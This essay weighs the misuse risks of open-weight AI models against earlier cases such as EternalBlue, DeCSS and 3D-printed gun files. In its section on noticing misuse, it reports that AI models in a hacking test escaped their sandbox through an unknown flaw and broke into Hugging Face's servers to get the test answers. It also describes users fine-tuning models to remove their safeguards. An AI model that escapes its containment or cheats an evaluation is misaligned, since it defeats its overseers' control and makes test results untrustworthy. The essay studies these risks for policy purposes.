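Kopriva's 2022 figure appears to be the latest published count of exposed machines. Panda Security's *EternalBlue Exploit* (2026) describes attackers still scanning for vulnerable machines but gives no number. ESET (2026) found that many intrusions in the first quarter of 2026 began with old flaws such as Log4Shell, which became public in 2021. EternalBlue is now a poor tool for starting another worldwide outbreak, but it could still do serious damage in an office or hospital with a few old machines.

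### Gun designs and DVD decryption

Gun files have not lost their harmful value the way leaked exploits do, because their targets cannot be patched. Better designs, such as the FGC-9, increased both the number of people who could make a working gun and the harm they could do with it. Cheaper printers added more makers.

DeCSS lost its value mainly because newer copying programs soon made it unnecessary and most viewing later moved to streaming services, which do not use DVD encryption. Neither change depended on the court orders, and the newer programs made copying easier.

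### Why an old model can become more capable

A developer can measure a model's abilities at release, but people who download the weights can improve it afterward. One way is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, which costs far less than building a new one. In early 2025, a research project called s1 fine-tuned an open-weight model from the previous year on only 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, and the model became much better at contest mathematics.

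Nobody had to plan for this later training when the original model was released. The same method could presumably improve other models of that generation, including Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, published in July 2024. A safety test of the Llama model that summer would have missed any abilities it could gain only through this kind of training.

Better tools can make a released model more useful without changing its weights. A program built around the model can let it run code, check the results and try again, which matters a great deal in hacking. Cheaper hardware adds users, since a model that only a company can afford to run today may run on a hobbyist's machine in a few years. The price of hardware matters less for someone who needs only instructions and some help with mistakes, because that takes very little computing.

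Training examples and tools may improve an old model without raising its harmful value. They usually work on newer models too, so the old model may still add nothing beyond what its substitutes offer.

### Hacking and biology

An exploit is tied to one flaw, so a patch can use it up. A model can search for other flaws, and its harmful value for hacking depends partly on whether it runs out of them. Lohn and Jackson describe such a search with the formula

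discoveries per week = *C* × *t*^(−*α*)

where *C* sets the initial rate, *t* is the number of weeks spent searching and *α* measures how quickly discoveries become harder. Simple automated tools that feed altered inputs to a program had an *α* of 2 to 4. People competing for rewards for reporting flaws had an *α* of about 0.4 as a group. With an *α* of 2, discoveries in week 52 run at about 1/2,700 of the rate in the first week. With 0.4, they still run at about a fifth of it.

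If an old model is like the simple tools, defenders can run it on their own software, fix what it finds and leave little for attackers. If it is more like the human group, it will keep finding flaws for years. Defenders can test which is true of an open-weight model because they have the weights too. Lohn and Jackson's figures come from studies of particular programs, however, and may not apply to others. Companies also keep releasing software with new flaws, so a model that has found all it can in today's programs may still find flaws in later ones.

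Defenders also have to fix the flaws, which takes longer than finding them, as the Glasswing backlog shows. Until they install the patches, every flaw a model helps attackers find adds to the number of exposed targets.

Protecting people against a biological attack is much slower than protecting computers, because software companies can send a patch to millions of machines overnight. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally fast, yet the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccinating most of the world took much longer. A vaccine also protects against only one disease or a few related ones, whereas a capable model might help an attacker with several.

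Better ventilation, protective equipment and disease surveillance can reduce the danger from many diseases at once, but they take years to build. If a model can give real help with a biological weapon, nearly as many people could therefore be vulnerable to that weapon five years after the model's release as on the day it came out. The model's harmful value would fall mainly if the same help became available elsewhere, which would not protect anyone.

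### Do old models stop mattering?

Old models may become irrelevant because better ones appear so quickly. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by a few months on hacking tests, and each new open-weight model gives attackers less reason to use older ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months for closed models would help against an AI takeover, because trustworthy closed models could warn people and help them prepare, but it treats deliberate misuse by people as more troubling.

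The argument works best where defenders can use stronger models to fix the flaws that weaker ones could exploit. A two-year-old model may find few flaws in a browser whose makers check it every week with the latest AI, but many in a small manufacturer's control system that nobody has checked.

The opposing view is that a model good enough to help with a particular kind of attack stays good enough. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer about biosecurity for policymakers, stresses the lack of monitoring and safeguards. A criminal would gain little by switching to a stronger hosted model if its provider refuses dangerous requests and closes suspicious accounts, so the old open-weight model could remain the better choice for years.

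Restrictions on new models could make an old one more valuable to attackers. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, or found a much better way than Moonshot's to filter dangerous knowledge out of training, the last capable model published without those precautions would have no good substitute, and people would keep improving it. The restrictions might still be worthwhile, because without them attackers would have an even more capable model.

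The irrelevance view is more convincing for hacking well-maintained software than for biology. Its main weakness is that an old model usually becomes irrelevant because attackers have something better. If a new open-weight model makes the old one obsolete, the old one's harmful value may fall almost to zero while the total danger grows.

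## Where model weights differ

The older cases are an imperfect guide to open-weight models. A model has many uses, so no single patch can prevent its misuse, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and run the model without a provider watching. However, the largest models need expensive chips, so restricting access to those chips could limit who can run them. The biggest difference may be the worst case. DeCSS could cost film studios money, whereas a model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to a pandemic, though there is little direct evidence on how much help models give.

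| | EternalBlue | DeCSS | Gun files | Large open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it works against | One flaw in Windows | One encryption system | People | Many kinds of software, and people |
| Can defenders repair the weakness? | Yes, with one patch | Not on discs already sold | No | For some uses |
| What the user still needs | A computer | A computer and a DVD | A printer, usually metal parts, and ammunition | Expensive chips, or a company that rents them out |
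| Ordinary uses | Very few | Watching and copying one's own discs | Making guns as a hobby | Very many |
| Worst plausible harm | Billions of dollars in damage, disrupted hospitals | Lost film sales | Shootings | Possibly a pandemic |

### One file with many uses

One patch was enough to stop EternalBlue, but no single repair can cover everything a model might help with. Software companies, banks, websites and DNA manufacturers would each have to guard against a different use.

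The same breadth helps defenders in one respect. A model that finds flaws can also help write the patches, which EternalBlue could not do.

Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that the danger in hacking comes from the whole system, not the model alone. An attacker also needs computing power, software that lets the model probe a target and check its results, and enough speed to try many approaches. A smaller model in a system built by security experts might do as well as a larger one. If so, an attacker who lost access to one model could switch to another, and removing any single model would achieve less than its test scores suggest. But the attacker would still need the rest of the system, including computing power, which it might be possible to restrict.

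### Safeguards that users can remove

The provider of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that check requests and answers, and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. The filters are separate programs, so a person running downloaded weights can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it.

Casper and colleagues report that users have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them expensive.

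Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data before release, as Moonshot did with hacking. Casper and colleagues describe several projects in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. In one, the filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. But filtering the data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

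Filtering seems to last better when it covers a whole field of science or engineering than when it targets a narrow topic or a general habit, such as being rude. That is fairly good news for biology, where the worst outcome could be a pandemic. Filtering is less promising for hacking, judging by K3.1 Pro's scores. It also does nothing about a model that is already public. Because safeguards can be removed, every response after release is harder, and the decision to release matters more.

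### Who notices the misuse

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI system had broken into some of its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a record of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The company could not tell from this record which model the attacker had used, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was its own software. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters turned off. The test was supposed to keep the models away from the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

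OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity because the models were running on the company's own systems. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the break-in, but it helped people trace the source and withdraw the model. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on a private machine, no provider would have had records to check.

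Developers of open-weight models also cannot ensure that AI-generated text and images carry a label. A hosted provider can add a hidden mark to everything its model produces, but someone running the weights locally can turn it off or train it away, as Tse and colleagues explain. That makes fake images and mass-produced propaganda harder to trace.

Some evidence remains even when there is no provider. An intruder leaves traces on the victim's network, which is how Hugging Face detected the attack. Intruders also often need other people's services. OpenAI's models used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. The companies running such services can close the accounts, much as hosting companies shut down the servers behind Cobalt Strike. None of this helps against a person who only asks a model running on a laptop for instructions.

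### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file, roughly 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. It uses only about 104 billion weights at a time, because it is divided into 896 "experts" and uses 16 of them for each small piece of text. But the next piece may need different experts, so all 896 have to be in the chips' fast memory.

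Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Moonshot advises running K3 on 64 or more AI accelerator chips. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) puts the cost of that hardware in China at more than 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. The chips alone would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

K3 can run on less hardware than Moonshot advises, however. The chipmaker AMD (2026) got it running on eight of its accelerators on the day the weights came out. AMD checked that the model could answer a standard set of math problems, but made no claims about speed. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on 16 Nvidia chips. Moonshot's figure presumably suits a company serving many customers at once, whereas an attacker with a single target might accept a much slower system.

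Eight chips are still expensive. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) puts the cheapest setup for running Kimi K3 at about 2 million yuan, or nearly $300,000. A successful ransomware gang could afford this, but most people who download the model out of curiosity or malice could not.

People can use K3 without buying chips. Companies outside China, including Fireworks and Together AI, supported it from the day of its release. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens on its own service (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Users can also rent chips and run a private copy. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips would cost $48 an hour.

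| How someone runs K3 | What they need | Who could refuse or notice |
|---|---|---|
| On their own machines | At least eight or so advanced chips | The seller, before the purchase |
| On rented machines | An account with a cloud company | The cloud company, if it checks what customers do |
| Through an online service | An account and a few dollars | The service, which can examine requests |

The cheapest way to use K3 is through a company that runs it for customers, which brings back some of the oversight that publishing the weights removed. The company can add filters, keep logs and close accounts, although nothing in the weights forces it to. A user who wants to avoid these controls has to pay for private hardware or find a company that doesn't apply them.

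### Chips and cloud services as chokepoints

Advanced chips could be to large AI models what barrels and ammunition are to gun files, physical goods that the user needs and somebody has to manufacture and sell. Sherman (2026) writes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. That is a reason to control the hardware instead of the file, and it fits what Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argued about chokepoints.

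The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The American Action Forum, a think tank, notes that the controls have since expanded to remote cloud computing, which would otherwise let a foreign customer rent chips it could not import.

An article in Lawfare calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. The warning is fair, but the gap might have narrowed even faster without the controls. The article also notes that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61 percent of usage among the top models. Those figures measure popularity, which could have grown whether or not the controls slowed the models' development.

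Slowing China's AI developers is a different task from keeping criminals from using K3. Training a model takes a very large number of chips, but a criminal group may need only eight or 16 to run the finished model, and an order that small is easy to miss. Export controls also don't stop an attacker in a country where the chips are sold openly.

Checks on cloud customers could help more. Cloud companies could verify who is renting advanced chips, cut off customers after a confirmed attack and share their names with other companies. This would inconvenience criminals, as losing a Cobalt Strike server did. But many ordinary businesses and researchers rent eight chips at a time, so a cloud company can tell very little from the size of an order. It would have to inspect the rented machines to learn what a customer is doing, and honest customers have good reasons to object to that.

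Chips are also a weaker chokepoint than gun parts because one set can run a model for hundreds of people, while a barrel goes into only one gun. A criminal who owns a set of chips can sell access to others. Chips also have far more legal uses than barrels, so strict controls would interfere with more lawful activity.

Smaller models weaken the chokepoint further. Developers can distill large models into small ones, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models already run on personal devices. Compressing K3 would be harder because its file already uses only about 4.5 bits per weight. A small model usually loses some of the large one's ability, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much of K3's hacking skill a smaller version would keep.

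The need for hardware therefore helps anyone responding to the release of a very large model, and it would probably reduce the number of attacks that unskilled people can run at once. It offers almost no protection if a model small enough for a laptop can do the damage. Lessig, the law professor who founded Creative Commons, has suggested chips with built-in kill switches for dangerous models. Such a chip would have to recognize a model after someone had modified it, which is much the same problem that blocking software faces with gun parts.

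### What a ban would cost defenders

Hugging Face used AI to investigate the July break-in. It first sent the attack records to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished days' worth of work in hours. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords and other sensitive material in the records on its own systems.

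If the government had prohibited American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Hugging Face would have lost the tool that worked. A ban can take away such a tool during an attack, when a company cannot wait for a provider to review its account. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The case does not show that open weights are the only solution. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Afterward, OpenAI added the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. If Hugging Face had had that access in early July, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, though it would have had to send its records to OpenAI.

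Hugging Face's experience may also not be typical. Unlike a village clinic, the company has skilled staff and its own hardware, and its business depends on open models. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, so it is not evidence that open-weight models are dangerous.

Commey's model also gives a rough idea of how long a restriction holds back each group. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate of *λ*, then

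share still without a substitute after *t* years = exp(−*λt*).

Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, 0.70 for ordinary defenders, and close to zero for unskilled attackers.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Still without one after a year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Ordinary defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
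| Unskilled attackers | Very long | Nearly all | Nearly all |

With these rates, a restriction that has lasted a year is holding back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers, but it is also holding back almost every unskilled attacker. Whether to restrict a model also depends on how much damage each group does, so even exact rates would not settle the question. A ban makes more sense if the main danger is a large number of amateurs than if it is a few professional gangs that will soon have something just as good.

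### How bad the worst case could be

Piracy using DeCSS could not cost studios more than people would otherwise have spent on films. A worm worse than NotPetya could kill people by shutting down hospitals or power supplies, but engineers could eventually rebuild the computers from backups. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and a disease deliberately designed to spread could be worse.

Because the possible harm is so large, even a small probability matters:

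expected deaths per year = added yearly chance of an attack × deaths if it happens.

Suppose a model's release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people by one in 100,000. The release then adds an expected 100 deaths a year. Nobody could confirm or rule out such a small increase from the record of past attacks, since centuries might pass without one. Losses from worms and DVD copying were frequent enough for people to learn from.

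*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and others (2026), reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-assisted biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern. This is a judgment about what might happen. Testing models on written biology questions cannot show whether a person could do the laboratory work.

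In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The result counts against the idea that a chatbot of that period could turn a beginner into a capable biologist.

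However, a trial can find "no significant difference" even when AI help has an effect. If a trial has two groups of 76 people and AI help doubles the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, about eight people would succeed without help and 15 with it, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. The actual trial used models from mid-2025, now well over a year old, and it tested beginners. People with laboratory training might benefit more from a model because they could recognize bad answers and carry out good ones. A better test would repeat the trial with current models, more participants and a separate group of trained biologists, using harmless tasks.

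### Do the precedents still apply?

Lawrence Lessig thinks open weights create "a unique kind of risk". In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, he compares them to a bomb that people give away with no sure way to defuse it. Lessig has spent much of his career promoting free software and used to sit on EFF's board, but he rejects the argument that because openness made software safer, it will also make AI safer. He points out that nobody tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb.

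Lessig is right that the argument from open-source software applies poorly to model weights. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and publish a correction, but no one can read the trillions of numbers in a model's weights this way. Nuclear weapons are a poor comparison too, because they have hardly any ordinary uses, whereas Lessig himself says that open models may be the only way for much of the developing world to get AI.

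Casper and colleagues make a more measured case that open weights need their own methods of risk management. People can modify the models however they like, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. Gun files share all three features, so none is new by itself. Combining them in a file with so many uses is new. Casper and colleagues also value open weights for research and for keeping power less concentrated, and they want developers to try partial access before a full release.

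Hugging Face argues that openness gives defenders the same kind of capability that attackers can get. The argument is persuasive for hacking, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and repair it the same day. It is much less persuasive for biology, because even if everyone has a model that can analyze viruses, vaccines still have to be made and distributed.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that open weights are risky but doesn't favor a ban now. He expects warnings first, because AI should make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one, and governments would then react strongly. He thinks campaigning for a ban before that would use up political influence and probably fail. He adds that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the median attack listed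 on Wikipedia killed no one.

A median death toll of zero is not very reassuring. If 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is zero but the average is 10,000. Alexander's point about warnings is better, and it describes what happened with worms fairly well, since WannaCry frightened organizations into installing the patch that later limited NotPetya.

A small attack is less useful as a warning when nobody can recall the model behind it. A provider could switch off a hosted model the same day. If the model had open weights, a government could ban later releases, but copies would still circulate and people could keep improving them. Waiting for a small attack before acting is therefore safe only if it comes before anyone has published a model capable of helping with a catastrophic one. Alexander concedes that AI may advance too fast for that, though he thinks that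 attacks would become more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would get people's attention first.

Tests of hosted models might provide a warning before any attack occurs. If testers found that a new hosted model gave real help with a biological weapon, governments and developers would probably have a few months to decide what to do before an open-weight model could do the same.
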